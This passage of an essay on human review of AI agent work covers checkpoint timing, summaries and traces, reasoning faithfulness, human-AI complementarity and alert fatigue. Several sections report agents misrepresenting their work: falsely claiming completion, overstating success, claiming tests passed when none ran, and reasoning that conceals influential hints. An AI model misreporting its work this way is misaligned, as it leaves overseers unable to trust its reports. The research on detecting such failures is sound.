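T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

The first term is the time the check takes, which the person always spends. If there is no error, the task continues from step j. If there is an error, the sum covers each step m where it could first have occurred. The person searches from step i + 1 to step m and corrects the error, the agent redoes steps m to j, and the task continues from the last good step, m − 1. V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible places for the next check.

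The formula depends on later values of V, so the calculation starts at the end, where a check is required and no time remains. It then works backwards, finding the best next check from each earlier step.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step task in which steps 4 and 5 each succeed with probability 0.85. Confirming takes one unit of time, and searching or redoing takes one unit per step. They leave out correction time because people must correct every error no matter when they find it.

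Suppose step 4 is known to be right. Only step 5 remains, so there is one check, with a 15% chance of having to search one step, redo it and face the same situation again:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), which gives V(4) = 1.53.

Now suppose only step 3 is known to be right. With a single check after step 5, there is a 15% chance that step 4 was wrong, which means searching one step and redoing two. There is a 12.75% chance (0.85 × 0.15) that step 4 was right and step 5 wrong, which means searching two steps and redoing one:

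T(3, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + V(3)) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53)

If this is the best plan, V(3) equals T(3, 5), and both come to 2.39. With an extra check after step 4, the time is:

T(3, 4) = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + 2.39) = 2.96

The single check is therefore better by about 0.57 units (0.85 − 0.15 − 0.1275). The extra check adds one unit in the 85% of cases where step 4 is right, because the final check is still needed. It saves one unit of rework in the 15% of cases where step 4 is wrong, and one unit of searching in the 12.75% where only step 5 is wrong.

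The same calculation shows what happens when the agent is more or less reliable:

| Chance that each step succeeds | One check at the end | Extra check between the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.42 | 2.27 |
| 0.85 | 2.39 | 2.96 |
| 0.70 | 4.30 | 4.49 |
| 0.50 | 8.25 | 8.00 |

The order reverses when the chance of success falls below about 0.62. The published formula doesn't reproduce the schedule that Zhou and colleagues printed for the earlier steps in the example, so their software may have used a slightly different rule.

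In longer tasks, checks are worthwhile even at higher reliability because an early error can spoil more work. In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, where confirming took 10 seconds, the model scheduled a check after nearly every step when the chance of success was 0.70 or lower. At 0.99, it scheduled only one check, at the end. When confirming took longer, the checks were further apart. A summary that makes confirming quicker should therefore make more frequent checkpoints worthwhile.

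### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. Thirty-nine of the 48 people (81%) preferred them.

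Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. People also spent 38% less time on each confirmation, because they had fewer steps to consider. This fits the argument about how much effort checking takes.

The overall saving is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. Each person did three pairs of trials that all contained an error, and a seventh trial that did not. The main comparison appears to cover only the pairs. At the success rates used in the model, about a third of runs would have no errors, and in those the extra checks could only add time.

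Waiting for the agent also took up 78% of the total time, so shorter waits accounted for much of the saving. A doctor who sees another patient while the agent runs would gain less from shorter waits, and each checkpoint would interrupt her. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a related mathematical model in which every minute spent reviewing one AI output delays all the work waiting behind it.

The bigger limitation is that the study measured time as its outcome. Although 81% of participants agreed that intermediate checks reduced errors, the reported results don't show that they caught more errors or produced better work. In medicine and law, a checkpoint that saves 36 seconds is of little use if the reviewer still misses a wrong dose or precedent.

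### When people miss the error

The model assumes people see an error whenever a check gives them the chance, and can then find where it began. This proved too optimistic in the researchers' own early study with eight people, where participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of those trials involved hotel bookings, where it was unclear what counted as wrong. In the other three, people playing the cooking game saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

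Perversely, the model would schedule fewer checks the worse people are at spotting errors. It measures only time, so a run that ends with an unnoticed error counts as a quick success. In the two-step example, if people notice an error 80% of the time and each look is independent of the last, a run with the extra check takes about 0.80 units longer than a run with a single check, up from 0.57.

Accounting for the harm from missed errors can reverse this. In the same example, about 5.6% of first attempts end with an unnoticed error with one check, and about 3.2% with two. The extra check is then worthwhile if preventing a missed error is worth more than the time taken by about 36 checks, or 36 minutes if each check takes a minute. Preventing a wrong dose or a court sanction can easily be worth more than that.

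A second look only helps if it can catch what the first one missed. If a doctor doesn't know that two drugs interact, a link to the interaction warning is likely to help her more than another checkpoint.

A missed error also misdirects later searches, because people assume that everything before the last checkpoint is right. Computer engineers face a similar problem when they save a program's state to return to after a fault. The schedules in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) include a verification immediately before the last save in each cycle. This guarantees a safe state to return to, unlike a tired lawyer's approval of an interim summary.

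Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a checker who can make mistakes. In their model, each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected and leaves less effort for every other check. Several small checks can still be better than one big one if each is easy enough.

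The paper's worked example compares two ways of checking the product of two matrices with the same total effort, using invented values for the difficulty of each check. Repeating the whole multiplication accepts a false answer at most 6.2% of the time, and running five quick random tests does so at most 3.3% of the time. If the full multiplication were half as difficult, it would accept a false answer at most 3.4% of the time, and it would accept true answers more often than the five tests. In this example, making one check easier works about as well as adding four more.

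Agents also miss errors when they check their own work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents tried to verify their work in 99.5% of cases, yet many wrong solutions remained. When the agents correctly detected an error, they repaired it only 49% of the time. The timing model also allows for failed repairs, but assumes that a person will notice them.

A hospital or law firm that wants to set checkpoints by calculation therefore needs to know how often its own staff notice errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests planting known errors in work that someone has already verified, then counting false alarms as well as misses. Running the same test with and without source links would show whether the links help people catch more errors or only finish sooner.

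## The objection that summaries reassure more than they reveal

An aid that only helps people finish sooner can do harm if it also makes them more confident in a wrong result. A lawyer who reads a neat summary of an agent's research may feel that she has checked the research, when she has only read the agent's report of it. She may then skip a check she would otherwise have made.

The most direct evidence for this objection comes from three small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, with 12 participants each. All participants worked for one large technology firm and were already familiar with AI agents. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code, or checked its work.

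### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read the standard trace, which contained every action, screenshots and short summaries of groups of steps. Participants and agent together got 1 of 9 attempts wrong when adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart, 5 of 10 when listing the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, and 10 of 12 when working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

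In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Every participant had the full trace, so the study shows that people miss errors even with one, but not whether the trace makes them miss more.

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. Participants used them to judge whether the agent's answer to a finished task was right, and could still open the full trace.

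| Summary | What it showed | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | A short account of the answer, with phrases that opened screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | Requirements the answer had to meet, and assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

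People did best with the specification, but they also took about a third longer. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, so extra checking may explain some of the advantage. The tasks also differed between summaries and may not have been equally difficult. On wrong answers, the gap between the flowchart and the specification was six judgements out of 23.

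On average, participants liked the specification most and the full trace least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would help them check an answer, the full trace came first. People may prefer a summary even when they suspect it is not enough to check the answer.

The third study tested a redesigned trace with 12 new participants. The redesign added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to highlighted text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Each participant judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the redesigned one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in this table are inferred from the published averages.

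| | Standard trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when catching an error (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small gain in accuracy comes entirely from two right answers that people rejected when they used the standard trace. People caught 54% of the errors with either display. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the redesigned trace and 271 with the standard one, a saving that would be pure gain under the timing model for checkpoints.

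People were also more confident with the redesigned trace when they missed an error. With the standard trace, they were much surer when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so hesitation was a useful warning, but with the redesigned trace they were about equally sure in both cases. A law firm that asks for a second opinion whenever a reviewer feels unsure would therefore get much less benefit from doing so.

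### How a summary can mislead

In the second study, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Some wrote that the steps were logical, or that they would have done the same. Other participants found errors by looking at the process, but a sensible process can still produce a wrong answer. An agent may search the statute, the appeal cases and the most recent decisions, just as a good lawyer would, and then misread what one of the cases decided.

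*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested whether an AI's reasoning persuades people even when they know it leaves something out. The researchers told participants that the AI lacked crucial information about personality fit. Their final decisions still agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The reasoning may have been sound, but it could not make up for the missing information.

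Ticks can also mislead readers by repeating the agent's mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the agent was wrong. A tick looks like the result of an inspection, and one participant said the ticks made the system look completely confident. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to false confidence, but they didn't test a version without them.

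An automatic checklist would have the same weakness if it relied on the agent's reports. In one test in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), when researchers withdrew a tool that agents needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, the rate at which agents falsely reported the task as complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. In a hospital, a tick beside "allergies checked" might mean only that the agent had reported checking them.

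Polished work can give the same impression without any ticks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 publicly documented incidents. In 224 of them, people could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it. In another kind of failure, nobody noticed the error before it affected others. For example, an A$440,000 report by the consultancy Deloitte contained invented research and quotations that came to light only after publication. Public incidents are weak evidence of how often such failures happen, but they show that the problem also occurs outside experiments.

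A summary of what an agent read also cannot show what the agent missed. In most of the failed searches for tuna recipes, the agent did not scroll to the appetizer section, and an accurate summary of the part it had read would not have revealed the missing recipes. Every participant in the third study felt on at least one task that the agent had not been thorough enough. One pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

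Agents don't reliably disclose these gaps. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Software could catch unread files by comparing the files an agent opened with a list drawn up in advance. That would work for the documents in a lawsuit, but nobody can list every court decision that might matter. Omissions in patient summaries are hard to catch for the same reason.

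Finally, the agent's account may not match what it did. In the one failed pizza order, a participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* looks for such mismatches in 5,851 sessions with coding agents, where software recorded every action independently of the agent's final report. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and the reports referred to about one action in eleven. Any summary has to leave most things out, so the unsupported claims are more troubling than the omissions. Among 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, a person reading the records found a supporting action for only 36. In one case, the agent reported that all tests had passed when it had run none.

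The researchers also asked a language model to judge the same 99 claims, and it accepted 66 of them. Using a second AI to check a report may therefore reassure users more than the evidence justifies. Comparing the report with the plan the user approved is no safer, because when agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work they had done.

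In other cases, an agent describes its actions correctly but exaggerates what they achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it examined overstated the success of the task. One agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. False accounts of actions also occur, and make up 10.3% of the user-reported failures collected in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026). Much of this evidence concerns software development, where records of actions are easy to compare with claims, and the rates may differ for agents that review contracts or patient records.

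### Whether stated reasoning shows how an AI reached its answer

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users often see this text or a summary of it. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. To test this, they often add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model then switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

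*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public. Their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so users cannot infer one model's faithfulness from another's results. The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

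A model's reasoning may mention a hint that its answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper by Young, examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have seen no sign of the hint about two-thirds of the time. Keyword searches are crude, however, and can miss a hint that the model paraphrased.

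Suppose a doctor writes that she suspects a blood clot in the lung, and the AI agrees. Her remark may have influenced the AI's answer, even if the answer cites only the blood test and the patient's heart rate. She would then treat the answer as an independent opinion, even though it was partly based on her own.

Planted hints are artificial, but models can also give unfaithful reasons without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Arcuschin and colleagues detected this through contradictions. For example, a model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

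There is also evidence against this objection. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how much 16 models' answers depended on each step of their reasoning. On five of six tasks, 74–88% of the steps written by OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary to its answer, but on the sixth, a set of medical questions, only 24% were. This may be because the model can recall many medical answers without the steps it writes down. If so, doctors have less reason to treat those steps as an account of how it reached a diagnosis.

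Zhang and colleagues point out that even unfaithful reasoning can contain claims a reader can check. Unfaithfulness is a bigger problem for people who judge an answer by how sensible the process looks.

### When the explanation is convincing and wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to decide whether difficult claims based on Wikipedia were true. People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Accuracy was 73% with relevant Wikipedia passages and 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT. People took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation.

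The similar averages conceal a large difference. The next table separates the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation gave the right verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

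People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Adding the passages raised their accuracy on the wrongly explained claims from 35% to 43%, but the gain was not significant, and people given only the passages reached 54%. Source links may therefore not correct for a misleading summary. People may read the sources with the summary's interpretation in mind, or stop looking once a passage seems to support it.

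Better AI would not remove this problem. If the accuracy rates in the table stayed the same, people would make better decisions on average with explanations than with passages whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, people would be right about 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages, but they would still go along with 65% of the wrong explanations. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could choose the explanations, even if it had a doctor review the output in order to catch the remaining errors.

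People in this experiment were less confident with explanations than with passages, whether their judgements were right or wrong, so overreliance does not require unusual confidence. People may follow an explanation simply because they have no better information, and some participants gave their lack of knowledge as a reason for trusting ChatGPT.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve, with answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

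Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures don't quite support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 75% of right answers, and those who saw only the answer accepted 60%, but both groups accepted 54% of wrong answers. People who saw a summary accepted 66% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. An explanation written afterwards to defend the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 58%, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about four judgements.

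Arguments for and against the answer worked best. With them, people's acceptance of wrong answers fell to 47%, and they accepted 68% of right ones. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, two-sided arguments also made people less likely to be misled by wrong explanations, but when the ordinary explanation was right, people did worse with two-sided arguments than with that explanation. The benefit probably depends on whether people can tell which argument is better.

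The helpfulness ratings are more damaging to the case for summaries. Palod and colleagues asked whether each explanation helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for only 56.5% of the actual reasoning traces, but for 83% of the explanations written afterwards to defend the answer. A different model wrote these later explanations, so they could not have been a record of how the first model reached its answer. People's sense that they understand an AI's process is evidently a poor guide to whether they do.

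### How far the objection holds

Other experiments show that explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when people saw an explanation after the AI's prediction, with no further gain in accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

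The effect is not universal, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 208 people in which explanations did not significantly change confidence. Average confidence was 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 with two kinds of explanation and 5.78 without one.

A better display can also help people find errors. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about what coding agents had done and where the agents had gone wrong. The participants did better and worked faster with a visual display than with the agents' ordinary logs.

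Designers sometimes treat higher confidence as a success in itself. *DiLLS* (2026) describes layered summaries of how a group of AI agents behaved, and reports that users' confidence in the failures they identified rose from 3.42 to 4.50. This increase is a benefit only if the users were also right more often.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' finding about missed errors is suggestive but weak. They estimate that the redesigned trace raised confidence by 0.85 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The estimate compares 11 missed errors with 11 others and treats them as independent, although they came from at most 12 people. It is also the largest of several differences in confidence that the researchers examined, so it is more likely to overstate the effect.

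Many participants in the third study also used the browser to redo the task themselves. This may have made accuracy more similar between the two displays and hidden a benefit or harm. Several said they wouldn't take so much trouble in everyday life. A doctor with a full clinic may not either, but a lawyer who has to sign a court filing has more at stake than someone checking the price of an aquarium ticket.

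A much larger study could settle whether this redesign creates false confidence. Researchers would need about 1,700 judgements with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy as small as the one from 72.9% to 77.1%, at the usual 5% significance level. If each person judged four answers with each display, as before, the study would need roughly 420 people.

Error detection matters more than overall accuracy here, and a smaller study could measure it. If about 200 people together judged 400 wrong answers with each display, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error detection rate from 54% to 64%. If the rates turned out equal, it could rule out a gain of more than about 7 percentage points.

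If the miss rate were the same as before, the 200 people would also miss about 180 errors with each display. With that many missed errors, the researchers could detect a rise in confidence of about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, a third of the rise in the original study. These calculations treat judgements as independent, but one person's judgements tend to be similar, so the study might need somewhat more people.

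The result would apply to doctors and lawyers only if the study tested them on material from their own field under their usual time pressure. Researchers should also include a group that sees only the answer and links to its sources. If that group caught more errors than the group with the redesigned trace, the ticks and summaries would be making it harder for people to check the evidence.

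## The view that human review costs more than it returns

Forced pauses and checkable summaries are ways to improve human review, but sceptics doubt that the review is worth having. They argue that a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI will overturn correct answers, and that a reviewer who has to approve hundreds of outputs will stop reading them. Both problems should get worse as AI improves, because reviewers will have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overturn.

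### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

A reviewer can change the result only by overruling the AI, so review raises accuracy only if it fixes more errors than it introduces. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sets out mathematically when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. This depends on how well each corrects the other's mistakes, and high accuracy on both sides doesn't guarantee it. The paper's seven clinical case studies also revealed what it calls a dominance trap, in which people may correct the AI less when it is much better than they are, and the team can lose the benefit of including a person.

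*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the results, which puts experiments with different scoring on one scale. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

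| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So people did better with the AI's help, but when the AI was better than they were, the two together did worse than the AI alone. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In a bird identification task with the same design, people scored 81%, the AI also scored 73% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI, though they didn't test this.

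In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most medical and legal review. Results varied widely. In tasks that required choosing between set options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). In tasks that required creating something, the difference was not significantly different from zero (+0.19). Diagnosing a patient is closer to choosing between options, and drafting a brief is closer to creating something.

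The comparison with the better of the two is also harsh, because a hospital has to choose between doctor and AI before it knows which will do better. Where the law requires a professional to decide, AI alone isn't an option, so the first row of the table matters most.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Participants typically did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (−0.17), although neither figure differs clearly from zero. The gap was wider when people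 also saw explanations, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so something else about them may explain the difference. Even if Berger and colleagues are right, much professional work resembles the experiments without feedback. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour, and a lawyer may never learn that a precedent she missed would have won the case.

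Better AI has not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which suggests that having a person review all of the AI's work may be a poor use of that person's time. That finding is only a correlation, though, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

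### The case for autonomous medical AI

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors applied this argument to medicine in the journal JAMA. They predict that AI alone will probably give better care than physicians, with or without AI, in five tasks. As listed in the opening of their essay, reprinted as Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, these are:

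- getting the relevant information from the patient
- drawing up a list of possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic disease

They add that physicians who check the AI's work for errors will probably make it worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some real medical work by 2030 (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (Physicians Practice, 2026) says that clinics buying tools that require a physician to sign off every output should ask vendors how that design will change as the AI improves.

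Some of the evidence for this view compares AI with unaided physicians. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. This shows that the AI is better at such cases, but not that a reviewer would make it worse. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) gives a more relevant result, a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians using it. The essay also cites *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 52 clinical studies and found that teams of clinicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

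Emanuel and his co-authors offer two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling, the loss of skills that people no longer practise. Researchers have seen it in endoscopists who got used to AI help during colonoscopies.

Algorithm aversion makes people trust an AI too little, the opposite of automation bias. The same doctor can show both, accepting a wrong diagnosis that sounds plausible and rejecting a right one that sounds odd, in which case review misses some of the AI's errors and also adds new ones.

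The essay's main weakness, which it acknowledges, is that most of the evidence comes from written or simulated cases. In these cases, someone has already gathered the facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) adds that many participants in studies where AI outperformed its human users had never used advanced generative AI. Practice might narrow the gap between the AI and the physicians using it.

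Some of the evidence involves real patients. In a comparison of 461 cases at the hospital group Cedars-Sinai, an AI system made the best recommendation in 77.1% and physicians did so in 67.1%. In a randomized trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Neither result covers all of a doctor's work, and adjusting a dose is a narrow task, but together they show that the argument does not rest only on exam questions.

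In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that medicine's long experience with trying to improve care quality is a reason for caution. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians.

Two of the four authors also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. That is a good reason to check which studies they chose. For example, they set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet their most striking figure about review comes from GPT-4, which is also out of date. Since newer models are better, the older evidence probably understates the AI's advantage, so this inconsistency does little to strengthen the case for human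 review.

Hospital records show how hard it is to judge human review. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed radiologists who used software to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully.

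When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of later scans within 30 days. Many of those diagnoses may have been wrong, though treatment may have dissolved some of the clots. Over the same period, each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled, and patients' mortality did not change.

### What repeated approval does to attention

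For decades, hospitals have asked doctors to respond to computer warnings. Prescribing software interrupts with an alert when, for example, two drugs may interact, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. For drug interaction alerts, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates an average override rate of 79.8%, and *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) gives 90%.

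Many alerts deserve to be overridden, so these figures don't prove that doctors are careless. At the teaching hospital studied in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, but pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. A single combination of blood thinners accounted for about half the alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues, however, found studies in which over 90% of overrides were inappropriate.

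Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to frequent warnings. It could arise because people have too much to take in at once, or because a familiar warning loses its effect. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. With each extra reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. New reminders did not lose their effect over the following months, so sending fewer reminders should help more than redesigning old ones.

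Alerts can help even when people override most of them. Almost all of the 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that alerts improved prescribing. Targeted alerts can also hold people's attention. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers, with a rate of 60% in both the first and last years. In Kenyan clinics, red alerts from an AI checker became less common over time. Making alerts hard to override has risks, though. One alert that nearly blocked orders for warfarin with an antibiotic delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

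AI agents have brought the same problem to other work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asks the user's permission before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that people give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience.

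People could be approving 97% of requests because that many are safe, or because they aren't reading them. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

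Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Anthropic also didn't report how many safe commands the automatic checker blocked in this test, which matters because a checker that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, the testers' refusals would have added little to the checker's. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so using both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

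People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of all the scans the radiologists read in that time showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same scans in a laboratory session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic.

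The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but simpler experiments support the explanation. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes how Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Adding reviewers may not solve this. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), 10% of items were targets, and individual annotators missed more than half of them. Combining more people's judgements didn't reduce the misses, because a majority vote repeats a mistake that most voters make.

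### Where review stops paying

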